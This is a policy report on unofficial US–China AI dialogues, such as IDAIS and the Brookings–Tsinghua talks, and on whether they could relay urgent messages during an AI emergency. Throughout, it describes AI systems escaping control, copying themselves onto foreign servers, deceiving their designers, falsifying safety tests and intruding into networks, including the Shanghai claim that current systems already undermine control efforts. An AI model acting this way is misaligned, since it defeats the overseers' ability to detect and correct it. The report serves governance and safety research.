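# Unofficial US–China AI Dialogues as Channels in an AI Crisis

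## Unofficial diplomacy and what an AI emergency would demand of it

Unofficial US–China AI dialogues are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists, former officials and security experts discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. An early example is the joint project on AI and international security that Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, started in 2019 (Xiao and Zhu, 2024, *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*). More followed from 2023. The two governments have rarely discussed AI themselves. After an official meeting in Geneva in May 2024, they did not hold another for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents involving advanced systems. In September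 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a line for alerts about serious AI incidents.

Most of the unofficial meetings exist to exchange ideas. It is unclear whether their participants could also carry an urgent message between Washington and Beijing during an AI emergency. That depends on who the participants are, whom they can reach and what the message is. An AI emergency here means an event, such as a model escaping its developer's control, in which officials have hours or days to respond.

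### Tracks, back channels and hotlines

Diplomats classify contacts between states by who takes part and whom they speak for. In track one talks, such as the Geneva meeting, officials speak for their governments. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, later conceded that the meeting produced no significant results (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*), but the officials there could have made promises on behalf of their governments.

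Track two means talks between people who hold no government office, such as scientists, scholars and former officials, and cannot commit their governments. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of one such meeting, held off the record over four days in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials, academics, think-tank researchers and people from industry took part on both sides.

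In track 1.5 dialogues, serving officials join the unofficial participants but attend in a private capacity. Americans and Chinese met this way from 2004 to 2019, usually in Beijing or Hawaii, to discuss nuclear weapons. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) describes a mix of think-tank experts, retired commanders, officials and active-duty officers, who met under the rule that nobody would be quoted by name. The line between track 1.5 and track two is not sharp, and *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014) notes that these same meetings were called track two until more officials began to attend.

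A back channel is a private route by which leaders or their trusted intermediaries exchange messages outside normal diplomatic channels. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, used one in 1971 when he flew secretly to Beijing to prepare Nixon's visit. Journalists often use the term more loosely, and the South China Morning Post has applied "backchannel diplomacy" to both track 1.5 and track two. This looser usage obscures whether a participant is acting for a leader, which would matter a great deal in an emergency. Wheeler counts Kissinger's missions as track one because he travelled on the president's business, whereas a professor at a track two meeting represents only herself.

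Officials can, however, ask private people to act for them. In November 2023, a week before Biden was due to meet Xi Jinping, half a dozen very senior retired American officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing. The Wire China (2024) reported that Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to sound out the Chinese side. Snodderly (2011), in *Peace Terms*, a glossary from the United States Institute of Peace, extends "track 1.5" to cases in which officials authorise outsiders to act as intermediaries. The retired American officers came close to this role, and their meeting was more like a back channel than a seminar.

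A hotline is a standing, authenticated line between two governments for use in a crisis. The closest US–China equivalent for AI is the incident channel of September 2026, but in mid-November EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

### What "unofficial" means on each side

American participants tend to be former officials, academics or company scientists. Some expect to hold office again. The Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks* describes the "revolving door" through which American research institutes supply staff to each new administration. The US government is also involved in these meetings. According to Roberts's *Taking Stock* (2020), the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency put about $5 million into the nuclear dialogue over 15 years, and the organisers consulted American officials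 beforehand about timing, substance and messages. Still, a scholar at a private American think tank generally doesn't need government permission to attend and can contradict the administration during the meeting.

The state is much more closely involved on the Chinese side. In 2018, seventeen analysts from eleven American think tanks told the Hoover researchers that Chinese institutes and universities needed central approval to host foreigners, and that the authorities vetted both the topics and the guests. A Chinese scholar had told one of the analysts that a written report follows every meeting with an American expert. Several institutes that host dialogues have links to the Foreign Ministry or the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

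All those interviewees were American, and the rules may have changed since, but other accounts agree with theirs. Chinese participants told Wheeler's American sources that they hold coordination sessions before travelling. The nuclear dialogue's two Chinese partner organisations had ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and to the Foreign Ministry. In Roberts's volume, Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, writes that everyone took part in a private capacity, but her list of the Chinese team includes serving officers from the General Staff and the missile force, diplomats, Commerce Ministry officials and scientists from the nuclear weapons complex. *Three Observations on China's Approach to State Action in Cyberspace* (Sulmeyer and Chang, 2017) describes a cybersecurity dialogue in Beijing in January 2017, where the two met representatives of several ministries and the security services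 were present through think-tank links.

The AI dialogues draw on a somewhat different group of people. The Chinese veterans of track two who appeared on *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, came from Tongji and Fudan universities and the research institute of Alibaba, the technology company. These institutions are not ministries, but they still work under the approval rules the Hoover interviewees described.

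This difference would both help and hurt in an emergency. A remark to a Chinese participant has a fair chance of being reported to some part of the state. The same remark to an American may never reach the government unless the listener has friends in the current administration. Chinese officials seem well aware of this. The Hoover study reports that after the 2016 election, several of them hurried to see a think-tank analyst with ties to the incoming Trump team, then lost interest once it became clear that the analyst would not be joining the government. But a Chinese participant has less freedom to say anything new without clearance, which takes time.

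Closeness to the state also does not guarantee influence over it. By the mid-2010s, several Chinese members of the nuclear dialogue had told the Americans that they wanted official talks. One said that Beijing "was not listening to us". An American may mistake a Chinese scholar's guess for the Party's position, and a Chinese listener may mistake a former American official's opinion for White House policy.

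### Four messages an emergency might call for

Suppose a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, has begun copying itself onto servers in several countries. The government of the country where it was built might send a warning that the model is out of control, meaning that it is acting outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The warning would have to describe what the model is doing and specify which connections to cut.

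In another case, an AI agent from one country might break into a network in the other, as agents did to outside systems in several 2026 incidents. The first country's government might then want to assure the other that nobody ordered the intrusion. Engineers trying to contain a model might only want to ask whether developers in the other country have seen the same behaviour and what stopped it. Either government might also propose that both take the same step, such as suspending one type of training run until they understand what went wrong. Milder proposals of this kind already exist outside a crisis, such as the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

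These messages place five requirements on whoever carries them.

Reach means getting a message to someone who can act on it, and who that is depends on the message. A warning has to reach an official who can order networks disconnected, while a technical question has to reach an engineer, not a head of state.

A message has authority when its sender is entitled to say what it says. Nobody outside government can state with authority what a government did or did not order, or promise what it will do next. Participants in track two dialogues do not represent the state "and should not try to", as a writer in Canadian Government Executive put it.

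*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) traces the original hotline to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which Washington and Moscow concluded that ordinary diplomatic communication was too slow for nuclear weapons. According to the Lawfare article, the Soviet ambassador had to hand his cables to a telegraph runner and hope that the man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

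A message is credible if the receiver has grounds to believe it. A government's assurance that it did not order an intrusion is the hardest kind of message to believe, because a government that had ordered one would say the same thing. Evidence of who was responsible may not settle the matter. The Chinese participants whom Sulmeyer and Chang met in 2017 insisted that attributing a cyberattack is nearly impossible, and that only the United States might be able to do it. Someone who believes that has little means of checking an American account of an AI agent's behaviour, even if it comes with logs.

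Confidentiality protects sensitive information that a message might reveal. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two risks in talks about advanced AI. These are proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build more dangerous systems, and unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a participant reveals how advanced a country's systems are, or where they are weak, against its government's wishes. In an emergency, even asking for help can disclose capabilities, because it shows that the asker has a model capable of the behaviour in question. Leaders also want privacy because they can drop a secret proposal without a public defeat.

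| Message | Needs most | Needs least | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that a system is out of control | Speed, reach | Authority | A company scientist with the logs may know more than a ministry, and delay lets the damage spread |
| Assurance that an intrusion was not deliberate | Authority, credibility | Confidentiality | Only a government can disown an act, and the other side has every reason to doubt it |
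| Technical question | Confidentiality, reach | Authority | The right specialist can answer, but both question and answer may expose capabilities |
| Proposal that both sides take the same step | Authority, confidentiality | Speed | Only governments can commit, and either must be able to refuse quietly |

These rankings are matters of degree. A warning that nobody believes is useless however fast it arrives, and an assurance has to come before the other side retaliates. Speed ranks low in the last row partly because even simple agreements can take a long time to negotiate. Sullivan writes that the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, a single sentence of common sense, took more than a year. If a step did have to be simultaneous and immediate, that record suggests official negotiators would struggle too. Once both sides had agreed, credibility would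 matter most, because each would need to know that the other had really stopped.

On this ranking, unofficial contacts are best suited to the technical question, where expertise matters more than official position, and least suited to giving the assurance. A retired general may sincerely believe that his government did not order an intrusion, but he cannot know unless someone in government has told him, and has told him to pass it on.

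### Calm-time dialogue and crisis messages

Many of the benefits of these dialogues come slowly. Wheeler concluded that the nuclear talks gained value only over repeated meetings, through common vocabularies, a better understanding of the other side's anxieties, and contacts that continued while official ones were frozen. Santoro and Gromoll estimated that building confidence takes three to five years. Working through basic concepts took about as long. The Chinese participants at first objected to the word "deterrence", which suggested blackmail to them, and looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. In the Brookings–Tsinghua project, a working group agreed on 25 terms, but the two sides still differed on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence in a weapon.

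This work would matter in an emergency. If "loss of control" means a software fault to one side and a runaway machine to the other, people will misunderstand a warning even when it arrives on time. People who already know each other will also know whom to call. Godek and Elmgren argue more generally in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that governments should develop channels before a crisis.

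But a dialogue can succeed at all of this and still be unable to carry a crisis message. The Brookings–Tsinghua group kept meeting twice a year even when US–China relations were at their worst, which is an achievement but also shows how slowly such groups normally work. Its members meet to explore possibilities, without having to decide anything quickly. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part, defended that freedom in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), saying that track two explores ideas rather than policies and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. That deniability lets participants think aloud, but in an emergency it leaves the receiver unable to tell whether a message has a government behind it.

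The nuclear dialogue offers a rough test because the American side used it for years to urge Beijing to begin regular official talks on nuclear weapons. The participants understood the request, and many Chinese members said they supported it, but it achieved little. A presidential summit in 2006 produced a commitment to talk, which came to nothing according to Santoro and Gromoll. In April 2008 the two defence ministries held an official discussion of nuclear issues, partly because the Americans kept asking, as Yao recounts in Roberts's volume, but they did not repeat it. By 2019, after 22 unofficial meetings, no sustained official dialogue had begun, and the American sponsor stopped funding the meetings. Beijing had its own reasons for holding back, including a fear that official talks would bring pressure to reveal more about its forces. A request that a government can put off for a decade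 is also very different from a warning that requires action the same night. Still, the case shows that a message can reach well-connected people, in a setting of real trust, without having much effect on their government.

Table-top exercises, in which participants talk through their responses to an invented crisis, come closer to a real one. Santoro and Gromoll found them especially good at getting Chinese participants to speak freely. This is presumably partly because participants don't have to call a superior before responding, a step that could take longer than any other in a real emergency.

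## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior AI scientists from China and the West discuss extreme risks from advanced AI and sign a joint statement. The group first met in October 2023 and had met five times by June 2026. Some participants build frontier models or advise companies that do, so they might know whom to ask if an engineer in one country had a technical question for someone in the other. In September 2024 the group proposed that governments prepare together for AI emergencies.

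| Meeting | Date | Organisers and partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | The case for international coordination |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance, verification |
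| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deceptive AI and loss of control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

### Organisers and funding

Four scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, handled the practical work. According to its account, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action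 at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the meeting was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks and inform talks between governments.

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum started as a project inside FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Heide had already studied the format for *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which draws on research into track two diplomacy and comparable past events to advise organisers. The guide came out on the same day as the first IDAIS statement.

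The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, and its public description of the dialogues does not name its donors. In China it has worked with government-backed institutes, including the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This choice of partners fits the approval rules that American think-tank analysts described to the Hoover researchers.

### Oxford and Beijing

The scientists first met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and released their statement on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists nineteen signatories, most of them academics at Western universities. Besides Yao and Zhang, the signatories working in China were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI.

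The signatories asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require outside audits of frontier developers. They also wanted developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The request most relevant to an emergency was for clear red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to terminate it and every copy immediately, and governments would cooperate to maintain the ability to do this. If copies were running in several countries, one government would have to tell others to find and stop them, and the Oxford text has nothing on how it would do so.

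The group left its red lines undefined at the Oxford meeting and defined them at its second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. The 24 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. People from Chinese companies also signed, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, but nobody from an American frontier developer did.

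IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which the signatories described as a first list:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be capable of copying or upgrading itself unless people have expressly approved the step and helped with it. The line covers exact copies and also any new system that is about as capable or more so.
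- Power seeking: no system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

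Enforcing the other four depends on the ban on deception, because regulators need tests that reveal what a model can do. But words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" leave a lot to judgement. A model that copies itself onto foreign servers has plainly crossed the line on replication, but an agent that breaks into a foreign network and does little damage may not have crossed the line on cyberattacks. The government whose network it entered would surely still want an explanation. Two governments could accept the list and still disagree about whether a particular event called for action.

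The signatories saw part of this problem and asked for research to turn the lines into working tests before any model came close to crossing them. They also put the burden of proof on developers. To enforce the lines, they proposed that each country register its largest models and training runs, and that access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules.

### The Venice emergency proposals

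The third meeting, in Venice, took up enforcement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories for the meeting, a broader group than before. They included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic; Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI; and Ong Chen Hui, a serving official from Singapore's media and technology regulator.

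IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warned that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time" and proposed that each state first create an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan for severe incidents. An international body would bring them together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The statement did not define a tripwire, but the word usually means a warning sign that triggers a response, both chosen in advance. Experts and safety authorities would together set up incident reporting and contingency plans, and revise their list of verified practices as the science changed.

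Over time, the international body could also check whether states enforced their own rules, and other states could penalise those that did not, for example by closing markets to them.

The signatories also proposed a "safety assurance framework", under which a developer would have to make a convincing case that a highly capable model was safe before deploying it. Monitoring would continue after release, with central databases of incidents and automatic checks that would shut down a model running outside its intended environment. Such a shutdown might stop an accident before anyone has to call abroad.

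The other proposal was to research verification methods, which one state could use to check another's claims about its AI systems. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. Such methods would make it easier to believe an assurance that an intrusion was not deliberate, but the signatories expected them to come after methods for checking developers.

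The Venice text outlines an emergency plan but does not define a severe incident, set a time limit for reporting one or identify the office that would receive a report at night. It also gives the signatories no role in carrying messages. Scientists would help design the reporting system and keep its technical guidance current, while governments would run it. This division of labour seems sensible, but it leaves open what anyone should do in the years before governments build the system.

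Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, compared IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, he credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which came six years after the first conference. The comparison supports the hope that scientists can shape what governments eventually agree, but it is little evidence that IDAIS could carry a message that has to arrive within hours.

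### What governments have built since Venice

Governments have built parts of the Venice scheme, though usually without the powers the signatories wanted. In November 2024 ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Commission, but not China. The institutes described themselves as technical organisations, whereas the signatories wanted authorities that could also respond to an incident.

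China's nearest counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which was founded by prominent Chinese AI experts and whose Chinese name describes it as a research network. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, called its emergence pivotal but expected it to face substantial challenges at home. The association is useful as a contact in China for foreign institutes, but it is less clear that it could give companies orders.

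The broadest international forum on AI is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states. Its next session is in May 2027. Because it meets so rarely, it can discuss rules for incident reporting but cannot manage an incident.

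In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as reported in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). This is the closest thing to the reporting system proposed in Venice, but it covers only two countries. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), officials had proposed a few days earlier that the channel cover incidents threatening national security. The Venice proposal would also have covered dangerous events that began as a company's engineering problem. No global contingency plan of the kind the scientists wanted is public.

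It is hard to tell how much the scientists have influenced government policy. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements in writing policy. Zhang, one of the conveners, gave no examples, but later Chinese statements are at least consistent with his claim. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, noted that "controllability" was an old theme of Chinese AI policy but that Xi's explicit reference to "loss of control" was new.

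Xi's wording may draw on the Venice dialogue, or on Chinese research and the events of 2025 and 2026. If it draws on the Venice dialogue, the idea took 22 months to reach a leader's speech.

### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 concerned AI systems that deceive their makers or escape their control. In Beijing sixteen months earlier, the scientists had treated deception as a future danger, something no AI system should be capable of. Their main new claim in Shanghai was that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they gave examples.

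The signatories, again 32, asked that developers be required to test advanced models rigorously before release, including by attacking them on purpose, and to monitor them afterwards. They asked countries to agree on red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. They also asked researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, so that developers need not add protections to a finished model.

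Deception by a model would also complicate a warning. A company that suspects its model has escaped would normally check its own tests and logs before alerting anyone. If the model can make those tests give false results, the company may notice the escape late, and a foreign government may reasonably doubt the company's account of how far the problem has spread. The Shanghai signatories included people who might have to judge such an account, among them Bowman again; Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun; and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to the American developer xAI.

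The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, turned to the misuse of AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the meeting's statement in both languages. The signatories predicted that within a year, terrorists, criminals and even individuals with few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They asked governments to harden hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, to test frontier models before release and delay them where necessary, and to require synthetic DNA companies to screen orders.

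The Oxford signatories had written only of "leading AI nations", but the London signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They also called it essential that leading AI countries share signs of AI-enabled attacks with one another. The two governments may find such attacks easier to discuss than an escaped American or Chinese model, since neither has to admit a fault of its own to report a criminal gang. Loss of control came up in London mainly as a future risk.

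The signatories also thought governments had been slow. "Some damage is now likely, as preparation has lagged," they wrote, nineteen months after asking in Venice for emergency preparedness.

### Whom the scientists know

Several people signed most or all of the five statements. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all five. Hinton signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, as did Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who works on AI governance. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed the first four.

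Participants in the dialogues also see each other between meetings. In March 2026, Heide took a Safe AI Forum delegation to Beijing to discuss safety with Yao and his colleagues (Tsinghua IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). A month after London, researchers gathered in Singapore for a separate exchange on AI safety. The steering committee for the resulting report, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), included Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Xue. So if one of them called another in an emergency, the two would already know each other, and the listener would probably take the call seriously as a scientific matter. Getting the message to someone who could act is harder, and the evidence on how that would happen is very uneven between the two countries.

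### Access to officials and laboratories

Most of the dialogues' documented access to officials has been in China. On the second day of the 2024 Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials were enthusiastic. A news story excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described their presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement.

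In Shanghai the scientists again presented their statement to senior officials and technology executives. During the meeting, on 24 July 2025, Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). The timing helped, because China's main annual AI conference opened two days later. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. That week, Hinton, Yao and Bengio also joined a session of the new Chinese safety association, alongside a vice-mayor of Shanghai and the head of a centre under China's state planning agency. The Chinese technology journalist 汪 (2025) named both officials in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*.

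Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Their presence among the signatories, along with that of Singapore's Ong, puts IDAIS close to the unclear boundary between track two and track 1.5.

These contacts are limited evidence that the dialogues could serve as a channel in a crisis. Apart from the Shanghai officials and the planning agency's representative, the organisers and reporters did not say who the officials were or which ministries they came from. The reports of enthusiasm came from the organisers. Chen used his meeting with the experts to promote Shanghai as an AI centre and encourage collaboration. None of this establishes that Hinton could telephone Chen in a crisis, or that Chen's office would know how to respond. Yao and Zhang, who live and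 work in China, are probably better placed than any visitor to find the right official.

There is very little public evidence that the dialogues have access to the American government. All five meetings took place outside the United States, and the organisers have reported no session with serving American officials. Several American signatories have held public office or worked closely with people who do, and Bengio and Russell are well known in Western policy circles. But a message from Yao to Russell would reach the current administration only if Russell happened to know someone in it.

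Ties to American laboratories are stronger, but they depend on very few people. Bowman works at Anthropic, and Hendrycks advises xAI. No employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta signed any of the first four statements. Signatories in China include people from Zhipu AI, ByteDance, StepFun and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but none from Alibaba or DeepSeek, two of the country's best-known developers. The scientists have more contacts than the signatures show, since Hinton worked at Google for a decade and many leading researchers in both countries have studied or published together. Even so, an engineer at DeepSeek with a technical question for one at OpenAI would need an introduction from somebody outside these lists.

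There is no public record of an IDAIS participant carrying an urgent message between the US and Chinese governments, or between an American and a Chinese laboratory, though it may have happened in secret. The organisers have not described any procedure for passing such messages, such as a list of emergency contacts or an agreed way to confirm who is calling.

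## Dialogues among former officials and security experts

Retired generals, former diplomats and security scholars hold their own US–China dialogues on AI, mostly about its military uses. Many of the Americans once worked in the offices that would handle an AI emergency, unlike most of the scientists at IDAIS. The best documented series, between Brookings and Tsinghua, had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Another series met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva.

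### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The project grew out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), described its origins in the 2025 Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. After the session, Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, who chaired CISS. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who then ran Brookings, started the project, and the two teams first met that October. The money came from the Berggruen Institute, which later hosted the scientists in Venice, and from the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation.

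Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, said the founders were worried about an arms race driven by misunderstanding. They also believed the useful rules on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and then spread, and they hoped rules for AI might do the same.

Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, has led the American team in recent years. It also includes Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both worked in government under Obama, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue names 17 people on the Chinese side. Most are scholars of international relations, and two are retired senior colonels who taught or did research at the National Defense University. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", so it is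 unclear whether any of those members hold office.

The organisers published nothing for the first few years. The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic, and the organisers made time for dinners and private conversations. Meserole thought the personal ties formed at the early meetings were a large advantage once the meetings moved to video.

Before the first rounds, each team also wrote memos explaining how it understood the topics. Meserole found the memos on how AI systems fail most useful. If one military believes that its rival doesn't understand these failures and will deploy unsafe systems, it has a reason to cut its own testing to keep up. The memos weakened that reason by showing that experts on both sides knew the dangers, though they could not show that either military would act on that knowledge.

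Schneider introduced invented incidents, at first as short written hypotheticals. She left it unclear whether the country in the story was China or the United States, so that players could discuss an accident without defending their own side. The group's first attempt dealt with AI and nuclear weapons, which participants were more willing to discuss than she had expected. Later the two teams took turns writing the scenarios, and each learned what the other feared most. When they met in person, they sometimes formed mixed teams and worked through an AI error that threatened to escalate a conventional war. Players in such a game learn how their counterparts reason, but they don't practice getting a message to the other government, because the other side is at the same table.

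The group's best-known product is its glossary. The Americans and the Chinese each published their own, beginning in August 2024, so that readers could compare what the two sides meant, though speakers at the webinar called it a common glossary. In February 2025, at the 12th round in Munich, the teams exchanged 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which contains the American definitions, defines "loss of control" as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it can deceive them or replicate itself. That would cover a model copying itself onto foreign servers. The glossary also defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which includes cases where governments can no longer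 tell whether the other side is escalating on purpose.

These definitions could help someone draft a warning that a Chinese reader would understand. But the American glossary states that none of them is official, and the duty officer who receives the warning may never have seen either list.

Members of both teams have since written more directly about crises. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response phases. A technical failure or a government's decision can start the crisis, and the other government sees only the resulting action. In a reply published with her paper, Kahl proposes that the two governments agree on standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled military system does something unintended. He also wants them to promise not to fake or manipulate official messages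 with AI, and to agree on ways of verifying a voice or a text. Sun Chenghao of CISS suggests building technical checks into crisis channels to help distinguish a malfunction from an attack. These proposals are all addressed to governments, and Kahl doesn't propose that the dialogue's members carry the messages.

### Official observers and reports

Xiao and Zhu write that the two institutes stayed in touch with their governments by inviting official observers, submitting summary reports to government departments and keeping those departments informed of the project's progress. An official observer is a serving official who sits in on an unofficial dialogue without speaking for the government. The observer can report the tone of an exchange as well as its conclusions, and can later tell a colleague whether a particular participant is worth listening to.

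Xiao and Zhu do not name the observers or the departments, or say what anyone did with the reports. With two rounds a year, officials would normally have received the reports months apart. The reports could still matter in an emergency if, through reporting, each team had obtained the name and telephone number of an official who knew the project.

Such an official probably exists on the Chinese side, since CISS does research for ministries, including the Foreign Ministry, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report summarises four meetings that CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held with Europeans in 2024 and 2025. It recommends inviting observers from defence and foreign policy institutions to make the talks more useful to policymakers. The organisers evidently thought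 that sending officials a report afterwards was a poor substitute for having them attend.

### The Thailand meeting

The meeting in Thailand brought Americans and Chinese together with experts from other countries. Before it began, DefenseScoop interviewed Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior American official who asked not to be named. Both described the talks in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*.

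DefenseScoop did not identify the hosts, but they were almost certainly INHR, which has offices in the United States and Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) describes a dialogue on military AI run by these two, which convened a working group on AI and biology in Thailand that same month. The charity Founders Pledge funded the dialogue. The dialogue's members come from 13 countries, including Russia and India, and include retired generals, diplomats, technical specialists and businesspeople.

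The unnamed official said the Chinese participants had at first preferred to discuss broad principles. The Americans responded with hypothetical cases. In one, a faulty algorithm causes a weapon belonging to "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" to kill a pilot from the other country. The participants quickly realised that in a tense relationship nobody would believe the government that called the death an accident. That government would have some way to prove it only if it had tested the system carefully and been open about it beforehand.

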